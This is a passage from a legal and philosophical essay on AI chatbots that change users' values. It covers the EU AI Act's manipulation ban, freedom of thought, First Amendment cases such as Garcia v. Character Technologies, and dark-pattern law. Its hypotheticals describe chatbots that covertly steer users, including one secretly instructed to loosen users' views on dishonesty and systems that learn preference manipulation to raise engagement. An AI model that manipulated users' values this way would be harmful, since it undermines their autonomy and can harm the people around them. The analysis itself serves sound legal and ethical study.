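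That conclusion goes further than the passage. The Commission is defining one kind of technique, and it lists an effect on values as one of several things the person may fail to notice. Under the same sentence, the technique must be capable of influencing behaviour, and the ban's other conditions still apply. When the Commission explains material distortion, it mentions how people form opinions and beliefs but not how they form values. It gives no reason for the difference, which may just be careless drafting.

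The Commission comes closer to treating a change of values as a problem in itself in two of its comments on vulnerable groups. It warns that services designed to keep children dependent could help shape their values and beliefs in potentially harmful ways, although it then describes the significant harm as physical and psychological. It also describes a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, and lists radicalisation among the effects that can amount to significant harm. Radicalisation usually involves a change of values, but the chatbots in the extremism examples encourage violence, so they don't show that the ban covers a peaceful change of outlook.

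### The argument from the wording

The case for the narrow reading has five steps:

1. A technique can meet the ban's second condition if people don't notice how it affects their values.
2. The article also requires the technique to distort behaviour, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.
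4. A change of values is not itself a decision. Nor is it a significant harm as the Commission defines the term, since the definition mentions only serious effects on physical or psychological health and on financial or economic interests.
5. A change of values therefore matters under the ban only if it connects the technique to a harmful decision.

Supporters of a wider reading can dispute the second step by citing the Commission's explanation of distortion, which refers to causing people "to behave in a way or to take a decision" that they otherwise would not have. A man who gradually becomes colder towards his children behaves differently, even if he never decides to. However, the article mentions only a decision, and a court would follow the article.

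A better argument relies on cumulative harm, which the Act's preamble expressly includes. Suppose a chatbot leads a woman to value her career above everything else. She works late instead of going to a school play, then misses a birthday, then stops phoning her friends. Each of these decisions does little damage, but after two years she may be divorced and depressed. This argument fits the article as written, because the eventual harm is psychological and follows from her decisions.

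Group harm is a less promising basis for applying the ban. If a chatbot made five million people slightly more tolerant of tax evasion, public services might lose a lot of money without any user being noticeably worse off. The Commission tells authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects, but it also wants the effects on individuals to be significant, and here they would not be.

The most ambitious argument that the ban covers changes of values relies on the ban's purpose. The Commission says the ban protects autonomy and human dignity, and should prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". By this reasoning, a company that secretly changes people's values to increase its sales treats them as tools, even if it doesn't harm their health or finances. The right to freedom of thought might also support this argument.

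But a court can't use a law's purpose to remove a condition, though it can use it to interpret an unclear word. Every technique that meets the ban's test for distortion reduces someone's autonomy, so the harm condition would add nothing if lost autonomy counted as significant harm. The Commission also wants a narrow interpretation, and looks for "objective and observable effects" when it assesses how severe a harm is. The narrow reading therefore fits the present law better, although under it the ban could still cover changes of values that do damage slowly.

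### A chatbot that loosens moral standards

Ingrid manages her elderly aunt's bank account and has always thought it wrong to use other people's money without asking. For six months she talks most evenings to a free advice chatbot, whose provider has secretly instructed it to make users more lenient about dishonesty. When she mentions a carer who stole from a client, the chatbot asks what pressure the carer was under and points out how badly carers are paid. The chatbot resembles the one that Teng and colleagues tested, except that the conversations go on for months. Ingrid comes to believe that a carer who takes a little of a client's money has done nothing wrong, but she has taken nothing from her aunt's account.

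The provider has placed an AI system on the market, so the first condition is met. The technique is probably subliminal under the Commission's broad test, because Ingrid doesn't know that the chatbot is trying to change her standards or that it has succeeded. It is also deceptive if the provider advertises the chatbot as impartial. It is less clear whether the technique is manipulative, since a thief's motives and circumstances are relevant to how harshly one should judge her.

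The distortion condition is harder. The provider's objective was to change users' moral judgements, and it could deny any interest in what they do afterwards. An authority would reply that people's standards affect their conduct, so the provider must have aimed to change both. However, Ingrid has not yet taken any decision she would not otherwise have taken, and nobody has suffered harm.

This doesn't settle the case, because the ban concerns the system, not only its effect on Ingrid. If thousands of the chatbot's users look after other people's money, an authority could argue that some of them are reasonably likely to take it. The authority would need evidence, and the experiments so far offer little, because they measured how people rated wrongdoing rather than whether they committed it. Without better evidence, the chatbot is probably outside the ban.

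Now suppose that Ingrid later transfers €30,000 from her aunt's savings to pay her own debts, and her aunt can no longer afford care. The ban covers harm to another person, and this harm is clearly significant. The provider could argue that her debts caused the theft, or that Ingrid knew whose money it was and what would happen to her aunt. But the Commission says an informed decision also requires understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and Ingrid didn't understand that. A company that deliberately weakens people's objections to dishonesty would also struggle to argue that theft was unforeseeable. If the authority can show that Ingrid would not have taken the money without those conversations, the ban probably applies.

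The case is weaker if nobody told the chatbot to influence anyone's morals. The provider might have trained it only to keep people talking, and it might have learned that users come back more often after hearing that they did nothing wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how such behaviour can arise. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them. The system loses 100 points for the first one, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and gains 100 for each later one, so its total is positive from the third onwards. They also prove that, in a simple model with two possible sets of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person's preferences if the new ones are easier to satisfy in the long run.

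A provider that gave no instruction can still fall under the ban, because the article also covers unintended effects. But without an instruction, the authority lacks its best evidence, and a provider that took precautions can argue that the behaviour was incidental. The provider could not use Ingrid's nightly visits to prove that the chatbot was good for her, though. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that engagement is poor evidence of benefit when the system has shaped what the user wants.

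The answer changes again if Ingrid asked the chatbot to help her be less hard on herself, perhaps because she felt guilty about everything, even letting her aunt buy her lunch. People have preferences about how their own preferences should change, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) considers these important for separating permissible change from manipulation. If the chatbot worked openly on her guilt, the Commission would probably regard this as lawful persuasion. But she would not have consented to a hidden effort to make her excuse theft.

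Consent can also become outdated. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant must override either the instruction she gave to protect herself or what she wants now. The Commission says that people should be able to choose freely, but it does not say which choice should prevail when they change their minds.

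### Why the comparison becomes unstable

To find that a decision was distorted, a court has to ask what the person would have decided without the influence. This is fairly simple when the influence was a lie. Someone who bought insurance because of a false deadline will usually agree that she made a mistake once she hears the truth. But people whose values have changed may hear the whole truth about how it happened and still stand by their decisions.

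The father who used to put his children before his career can either stay in his present job and be home every evening (option A) or accept a senior post in another city (option B). The numbers measure how good each option is by the values he held before and after a year of conversations with a chatbot.

| | A: stay | B: move |
|---|---|---|
| By his old values | 10 | 4 |
| By his new values | 3 | 9 |

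He moves. Without the chatbot he would have stayed, so in one sense he has taken a decision he would not otherwise have taken. But if he were now told everything the chatbot did, he would still prefer B by 9 to 3. The Commission compares people's decisions both with what they would do without the technique and with what they would do if fully aware of it. The two comparisons often agree when the technique is a lie, but here they give opposite answers.

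It is also unclear whether he has lost anything. Moving makes him 6 points worse off by his old values and 6 points better off by his new ones. If the chatbot had instead falsely told him that he could do the new job from home, B might also have scored 9, but the score would have returned to 4 when he learned the truth. A real change of values has no such correction. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) puts it, the new preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the old ones.

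The numbers can't show whether the change was good either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a person who puts career before relationships has the same ranking of options whether this comes from ambition or from social pressure. Carroll and colleagues found that they could make influence seem desirable or sinister by changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same. The father's scores would be identical if a wise friend had helped him realise he was using his children as an excuse to avoid difficult work.

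Finally, the father's values might have changed without any chatbot, for example as his children grew up or his colleagues were promoted. Carroll and colleagues therefore measure influence against the way a person's preferences would have developed if the AI system had done nothing. This is the right comparison in principle. A company could estimate the average effect on a large group by withholding the chatbot from some people at random, but it would not learn what this particular father would have come to value.

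Ingrid's case is easier because nobody needs to choose between her old and new values to see that her aunt has been harmed. The ban works best against harms almost anyone would recognize, such as lost savings, injury or serious depression. It is least useful when a man has become estranged from his children but is pleased with his new job.

### Which values should count

One answer is to judge a decision by the values the person had before the influence began. By this standard, the father should have stayed, since A beats B by 10 to 4. This gives a manipulator no reward for changing him, but it treats whatever he believed at the start as correct. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even though he would eventually have questioned them. Similarly,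 if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the beginning, this standard would favour keeping him one.

Following people's earlier values can even lead them into lives they hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike it once he becomes one. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, and if it serves his original ambition, it will keep him writing for years while he is miserable.

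Judging by what the person later endorses avoids this, but makes it much too easy to justify manipulation. For example, Bob is glad to be a conspiracy theorist, and the father is glad that he moved. A similar problem affects "nudges", which are small changes in how governments present choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed to assess nudges by whether people end up better off by their own judgment. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses cases where people approve of a nudge only because it has altered their values. In a blog post of the same title, he imagines a government nudging him into adopting a child. He would come to love the child and approve of the nudge, but he still thinks that the government would have overstepped its role.

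The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like becoming a parent transformative because they teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what people care about. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no single answer when an experience is transformative, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think a person's overall welfare might still settle some of these cases. For the father, that would mean asking whether he sleeps well, has friends and enjoys his work, although those things are hard to weigh against the evenings he no longer spends with his children.

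A court could also give both sets of values some weight. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and suggests that the self who decides now owes the others some consideration. With equal weights, the father's two options tie at 6.5. If his old values get 60% of the weight, staying scores 7.2 and moving 6.0. If they get 40%, moving scores 7.0 and staying 5.8. The verdict depends on the weights, and a court has no obvious way to choose them. If it counted every year of his life equally, it would favour whichever values lasted longer, and so would be most lenient towards manipulators whose changes lasted longest.

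Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules for AI systems and find that all of them either risk encouraging undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows an AI system to influence a person only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to have. This rule would protect the father, whose old values count against the move. But it would also stop an assistant from helping a committed racist become more tolerant if his present values opposed the change. In several of their examples, the system may only do nothing.

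### Judging the change by its history

The remaining approach is to look at how people came to have their values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two academics. Ann has become devoted to her work over many years. Beth is more easy-going until her dean hires brainwashers, who give her exactly Ann's values overnight. Both women are now equally happy with their values, so a test that considered only what they value now could not distinguish them. Mele argues that only Ann is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

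Brainwashing is a poor model for how a chatbot influences people, however. Ingrid heard an excuse, thought about it and agreed, then did the same the next evening. The chatbot influenced her through her own judgement, so it is hard to say that it bypassed that judgement.

John Christman's 1991 account deals with Ingrid's case better. On this account, a desire is fully a person's own only if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be reasonably clear, without self-deception or anything else that prevents her from thinking properly. Ingrid would probably have stopped using the chatbot if she had seen its instructions, so her new leniency is not fully her own. An authority could test this by showing the instructions to other users and asking whether they want to continue.

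One problem with Christman's test is that people also resist changes for bad reasons. A man who dislikes foreigners might refuse to join a football team if he knew that six months with his Turkish teammates would make him fond of them. His new tolerance then looks suspect on the test, because he would have resisted it. The result can also depend on when the person is asked. Ingrid would have objected to the chatbot's instructions in January but may find them sensible by June, and her values didn't change on any particular evening.

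In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI designers must ensure that their systems neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy mainly by how far people determine the change themselves. A chatbot that always agreed with its users, for example, might prevent legitimate change by stopping them from growing out of their prejudices, and a law that compared people only with their former selves would not treat this as a harm. But self-determination comes in degrees, and she accepts that people will disagree about particular cases.

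Despite these problems, the history of a change in values is the most useful test for the AI Act, because the ban already depends on which technique the system used. But the harm condition still applies, so even a change brought about by thoroughly disreputable means falls outside the ban if it is unlikely to lead to significant harm.

### Whether the law should protect existing values

Some people would say this is how it should be. Education, art and friendship all change people's values, often without their fully noticing, and few would want to do without them. Nobody checks a person's existing values before they fall in love, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, tends to change which people and activities they care about.

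Kanwal and Tran add that many institutions change people's preferences on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit. Modern schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Feminist scholars have objected to taking existing preferences at face value, since a woman may have learned to put everyone else first because of unequal power rather than free choice. A law that froze people's values would protect the results of earlier influence, including advertising and prejudice, from all later influence.

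This is a good argument against protecting the values themselves, but a less convincing defence of secret influence. Pupils know that a teacher is trying to teach them, and they can argue, ask their parents or read another book. Ingrid didn't know there was anything to argue with. Sharma and colleagues accept that some deference is reasonable, such as children's deference to their parents, but they think that people have to discover their own values. An AI system that substitutes its judgement for the user's therefore risks disempowering that person, even if the intention is good.

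Friends and parents also influence people without announcing it, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference. Scale is part of it. A friend with odd views about money affects a few people, who hear other views from everyone else they know, whereas a provider can give one instruction to a chatbot with millions of users. The provider may also profit from the change, and its users can't easily find out.

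Lawmakers could respond to that danger without protecting anyone's existing values. They could ban secretly instructing a chatbot to change its users' values. Like the broadcasting rules on hidden messages, the ban could apply without proof of harm. It would cover Ingrid's chatbot from the first evening, long before her aunt lost any money. A chatbot that learned the same behaviour from training for engagement would fall outside the ban, because nobody had instructed it to change users' values.

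## Freedom of thought and freedom of speech

Freedom of thought protects the user's mind, which gives lawmakers a reason to ban secretly instructing chatbots to change people's values. Freedom of speech limits what they can ban, because it may protect both the company that provides the chatbot and the users who want to hear from it. These two human rights also affect the bans that already exist.

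### What freedom of thought protects

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but may never interfere with thought itself, even in a national emergency.

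The treaties don't define "thought". *Freedom of thought* (2021), a report to the UN General Assembly by Ahmed Shaheed, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, was the first attempt within the UN to set out fully what the right covers. Some scholars exclude emotions and preferences, while others regard emotions as part of thinking. On the first view, an app that gives someone a taste for jazz has not affected her thoughts. Values have a stronger claim to protection than such tastes. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says the right covers thought "on all matters", and the European Court of Human Rights has suggested that thoughts can include an intention to vote for a party or the choice of a child's name. A father's conviction that his children matter more than his career is surely as much a thought as these.

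Shaheed identifies four possible elements of the right:

1. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts.
2. Nobody may punish people for their thoughts, including thoughts that the authorities have wrongly attributed to them.
3. Nobody may alter people's thoughts in impermissible ways.
4. States should create conditions in which people can think freely.

The third element matters most for chatbots, and it is hard to define because people influence one another's thoughts all the time. Shaheed reports that scholars consider three kinds of alteration impermissible. Coercion uses force or threats, such as denying someone a job or medical care unless they give up their religion. Modification changes the brain directly without free and informed consent, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation. Manipulation works by controlling a person's own psychological processes.

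Shaheed suggests distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion by asking whether the person freely consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the attempt, whether the influencer exploited an imbalance of power, and whether the influence was harmful. Some commentators think harm separates manipulation from permissible influence, while others think it only makes manipulation worse.

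Ingrid had not consented to her advice chatbot's secret instructions, could not easily have discovered them, and had far less control over the conversation than the provider did. If harm isn't required, the chatbot may have interfered with her freedom of thought well before she took any money from her aunt, when the AI Act's ban would probably not yet apply.

### Why the right is hard to use

In practice, the right would give Ingrid little help. Human rights treaties bind states, so she could not sue the provider for breaching Article 18. She could argue that her government should have protected her from the provider, since states generally have a duty to protect human rights. But Shaheed says it is uncertain what that duty would involve for freedom of thought.

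She would also find few judgments to rely on. When Shaheed reported, the Human Rights Committee had not examined freedom of thought in any of the cases where people invoked it, with one possible exception. In two of those cases, it found a violation of freedom of expression and considered it unnecessary to examine freedom of thought as well. The European Court has similarly avoided the subject. Shaheed quotes a description of freedom of thought as "the only human right without any real application". In a *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021), published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, eight Nordic and Baltic countries agreed that the right's scope and content remain underdeveloped.

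National courts have occasionally gone further. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that political microtargeting, in which parties use personal data to tailor messages to individuals or small groups, threatened "ideological freedom". Scholars interpret this constitutional principle as combining freedom of thought and opinion. The ruling is a useful precedent for chatbots that profile voters, although it comes from one country and concerns politics.

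A more basic problem is that there is no agreed test. Shaheed gives his questions no fixed weights and accepts that their importance may vary from case to case. An imbalance of power may matter most when a platform filters what children see, whereas a parent's influence may be impermissible only if it causes harm. This flexibility seems sensible, but it gives companies little idea of where the limit is.

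Freedom of thought is protected absolutely, so no reason can justify interfering with it. With most other rights, a court can find that a government interfered and then accept that it had a good reason. With freedom of thought, the court can weigh competing interests only when it decides what counts as interference. A broad definition could forbid public health campaigns, so courts are likely to choose a narrow one, which would leave out much of the gradual influence that chatbots might have.

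### The Council of Europe and neurorights

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) deals more directly with software. The organisation, which is separate from the EU, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee of Ministers warned that personalised and "sub-conscious" persuasion by algorithms may affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently, and recognised that machine learning can influence emotions and thoughts as well as purchases.

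The ministers described unacceptable manipulation as influence that may be subliminal, exploit vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or undermine the independence and authenticity of people's decisions. Much of this resembles the AI Act's list of techniques, but the declaration doesn't require significant harm. The declaration is not binding, and the ministers didn't settle where persuasion becomes unacceptable manipulation. They encouraged governments to hold public debates about it.

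In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, legislation must also give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Campaigners call such protections "neurorights".

Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, had bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Its American maker, Emotiv, stored his recordings, and he could not export them without a paid licence. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the Chilean authorities to examine the device. The case shows that a court can enforce neurorights against a private company. However, it concerned the collection of brain data, and nobody had to prove that the headset changed Girardi's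 thoughts.

In November 2025 the member states of the UN agency UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which measures or alters nervous system activity. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against non-therapeutic use on children. Like the Council of Europe's declaration, it isn't binding.

These measures are a poor fit for chatbots, which can influence people without measuring or stimulating their brains. A provider could comply with every rule on brain data while its chatbot made users more lenient about theft. Chile's wider reference to mental integrity might cover this, but the Emotiv judgment doesn't settle whether it does.

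### Vance v. Judas Priest

Any American ban would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The best-known case on hidden influence began in December 1985, when two young men in Sparks, Nevada, attempted suicide together after a day of drinking and smoking marijuana. Raymond Belknap, 18, died. James Vance, 20, survived with severe injuries and died three years later. Vance had written to Belknap's mother that alcohol and heavy metal music, such as that of the British band Judas Priest, had "mesmerized" them. The families sued the band and its record company, CBS.

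The families could not simply blame the lyrics, because in July 1988 a California appeal court had rejected a similar claim by the parents of John McCollum against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, ruling that the First Amendment protected his song. According to *Satan, Subliminals, and Suicide* (Brackett, 2018), the families' lawyers therefore blamed subliminal messages instead. They claimed that the song "Better by You, Better than Me" hid a barely audible command, "Do it", and that other songs on the album *Stained Class* contained messages audible when played backwards. CBS's lawyer, quoted in Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?*, called the subliminal argument a way around the First Amendment.

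The Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1988) reports that the judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, ordered CBS to hand over the master tape and said there would be no trial without evidence of hidden messages, because the First Amendment protected the music and lyrics.

In 1989 Judge Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment did not protect subliminal messages. *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (Silverglate, 1990) quotes his reasoning at length. Whitehead considered three common justifications for free speech, which are that open debate helps people find the truth, that democracy needs political discussion, and that self-expression is part of personal development. He thought all three depended on an exchange of ideas, whereas a hidden command gives listeners nothing to consider or answer and is intended to influence them without their knowledge. *Are subliminal messages legal?*, a University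 of Michigan web page, explains that he also said people have a right to be free from unwanted speech, and that subliminal messages invade their privacy because they cannot avoid them.

After a month-long trial without a jury, Whitehead nevertheless ruled for the band and CBS in August 1990. He found that the words "Do it" could be heard, but that they were a chance combination of the singer breathing out and a guitar sound. The families had not proved that anyone put the message there intentionally, or that it had caused the suicide and attempted suicide. The strongest scientific evidence at the trial had shown only anxiety, distress or tension, which did not come close to explaining what the two men did. Whitehead left open the possibility that later research would show more.

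Silverglate objects to the 1989 ruling because almost all speech affects people in ways they don't consciously notice. Tone of voice, gestures and background music change how people understand a message, and painters and musicians use such effects deliberately. If courts withdrew protection from this part of speech, nobody could know in advance what was safe to publish. This is a serious objection to the broad definition of "subliminal", but it is a less convincing reason to protect hidden commands, which an artist could usually leave out without losing much.

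The state trial court's ruling did not bind other judges, but it had some influence. In 1991 a federal judge in Georgia, Duross Fitzpatrick, dismissed another case against Osbourne because the parents had failed to show that his song contained a subliminal message. He said such a message would have deserved little or no First Amendment protection, and compared it to misleading advertising.

Neither judge had to consider a chatbot. Whitehead's objection to influence that people don't know about seems to apply to Ingrid's chatbot, but his argument about the exchange of ideas mostly doesn't, because she could read every sentence and disagree with it. A court could treat the secret instructions like a hidden command, or treat the conversation as ordinary debate with a partner who had an undisclosed motive.

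### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main American ruling on chatbots and free speech also followed a suicide. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, as well as Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death.

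The company asked the court to dismiss the case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company relied on decisions in which courts had rejected claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led to a young person's suicide. It also argued that Garcia's proposed changes to the service would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, a university in Tennessee, she accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots. The company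 had compared its service with protected media, and she wanted to know how they were similar.

Conway left open whether chatbots have free speech rights, though some headlines overstated the decision as a ruling that they have none. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the company relied on the rights of listeners although it was not a listener, and that it was unclear whether the company claimed to be the publisher.

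The question didn't reach a higher court. A company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech organisation FIRE. The parties settled in January 2026. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that Conway had allowed claims about defective design and failure to warn by treating the app as a product for that purpose, without deciding that it was one. The Judas Priest families' lawyer had similarly argued that the album was a defective product.

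Defamation cases have taken a different approach. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The judge ruled this way partly because Walters, a public figure, had not shown that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The First Amendment requires this proof to protect speech about public figures, so the judge in effect treated the chatbot's output like a publisher's. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These cases show that companies may have to defend what their chatbots say even if the output counts as speech.

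Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a case in which the widow of a man killed at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting. By contrast, Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative, letting the government decide what AI may say, would be worse.

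### Truthful manipulation under the First Amendment

If chatbot output is speech, an American version of Article 5(1)(a) would be easiest to defend when applied to commercial deception. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a state could stop an insurer's chatbot from inventing a deadline. A ban on manipulation that contains no falsehoods would be much harder to defend.

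American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Courts make exceptions for a few kinds of speech, such as obscenity, defamation and incitement, but not for truthful manipulation.

Incitement, perhaps the closest exception to free speech protection, hardly ever covers gradual influence. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 test, speech is incitement only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. In the McCollum case, the California court explained that speech meant to lead to action at some indefinite time doesn't qualify. A chatbot that spends six months making its users more tolerant of theft is therefore harder to restrict than one that tells them to steal tonight. Texas avoids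 some of this difficulty by limiting its ban to AI systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime.

In 2011 the Supreme Court also held that a state may not restrict speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. The Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to target their marketing. Truthful advertising generally receives less protection than political speech, but most chatbot conversations are not advertisements.

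Lawmakers would also need strong evidence. In another case from 2011, the Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies did not prove that the games caused aggression. The present evidence on chatbots and values would face the same objection, since little of it concerns conduct. Some US states require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and these laws are easier to defend because they leave companies free to say what they like.

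### Proportionate limits in Europe

European law gives governments more room to restrict speech. Article 10 of the European Convention protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas, for companies as well as individuals. But it allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law, serve a listed aim, and are necessary in a democratic society. The aims include protecting health and "the rights of others", so a government could argue that a restriction protects users' freedom of thought.

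The court then asks whether the restriction is proportionate. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. An animal rights group had wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that the ban helped stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate, and noted that the group could still use other media. The ban applied even to advertisements that were neither false nor harmful.

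The EU's Court of Justice would judge the AI Act under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has similar rules. Article 5(1)(a) is easier to justify because it requires material distortion and significant harm, so it does not affect most speech. A ban on secret instructions to change users' values would not have these limits. Its defenders would have to argue that it restricts very little, since a provider could still make the same case openly. Defending the ban would be harder if it covered political campaigns, because European judges protect political speech more strongly than advertising.

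### Whether listeners' freedom can limit speakers

The best argument for limiting the speaker is close to Whitehead's. People value free speech largely because listeners can examine what they hear and accept or reject it. Someone who secretly prevents them from doing so undermines that reason for protecting speech. Ingrid's provider could publish an article saying that society judges poor thieves too harshly, and she could agree or disagree. Banning its secret instructions would still allow the article, so the public would lose no ideas.

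The strongest argument against such a limit is that governments would enforce it and might abuse it. Governments committed most of the worst violations in Shaheed's report, including China's detention of Uighurs in "re-education" camps. He also reports fears that states will use a duty to promote free thought as an excuse to control information. An official who can ban influence for failing to respect people's autonomy might ban the opposition's chatbot as manipulative but allow the government's as informative. The US Supreme Court has called speech "the beginning of thought", and bans would also harm listeners, who need other people's speech to develop their own thoughts.

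This is a powerful objection to a general ban on manipulative speech, especially one that covers open appeals to guilt, fear or pride. An authority would have to decide how much emotion is too much, and people's answers would depend partly on their politics. The objection is weaker against a ban on secret instructions. Officials enforcing that ban would need to find out what the provider had told the chatbot to do, but they would not have to decide whether leniency towards thieves is a good idea.

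Even this narrower ban would need careful drafting, because providers routinely instruct chatbots to be polite or to discourage cruelty, and such instructions might also affect users' values over time. A law could allow these instructions if providers published them. That would respect users' freedom to choose, but disclosure might not protect them from the influence, as the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest.

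## Manipulative design and emotional dependence

Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating what companies build instead of what happens in people's minds. An official can check whether a website hides its "cancel" button, or whether a chatbot begs users to stay, without knowing what those users value. Two groups of laws take this approach. One targets deceptive design (also called dark patterns), meaning interfaces built to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The other targets emotional dependence, a reliance on a chatbot for companionship or comfort that the person finds hard to give up.

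### Online platforms in the EU

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making one option more prominent than another, asking again for a choice users have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 25 does not require significant harm.

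But it has two large gaps. First, it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot reaches nobody else, so the article probably doesn't cover most chatbots. It may partly cover an app where people publish chatbot characters for others to use. Small companies are generally exempt.

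The second gap is that Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. Together, those laws deal with most sales tricks and most misleading requests for consent, so Article 25 adds much less for consumers than for businesses. It still helps a shopkeeper whom a marketplace tricks into paying for a more prominent listing, because the directive protects only consumers.

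### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, relies on much older and more general wording. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. Falsely advertising a companion app's chatbot as a licensed therapist would be a clear case of deception.

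If the pressure contains no falsehood, the FTC has to show that it is unfair. This means that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the last requirement, a company could argue that its chatbot comforts far more people than it harms. The AI Act's ban has no equivalent requirement.

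The kind of injury the FTC must show is another obstacle. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A woman who pays $40 a month because an app hides how to cancel has plainly suffered an injury. If she instead spends every evening with a free chatbot and loses touch with her friends, the FTC would probably need evidence that this had damaged her health.

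The agency can also demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would close most of the gaps in Article 25. It is not yet law, and the final text may differ considerably from the proposal. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force.

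Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, this closely follows the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. A chatbot provider could no longer avoid the ban by showing that it does not run a platform. A likely effect on consumers would be enough to breach the article, as in present consumer law.

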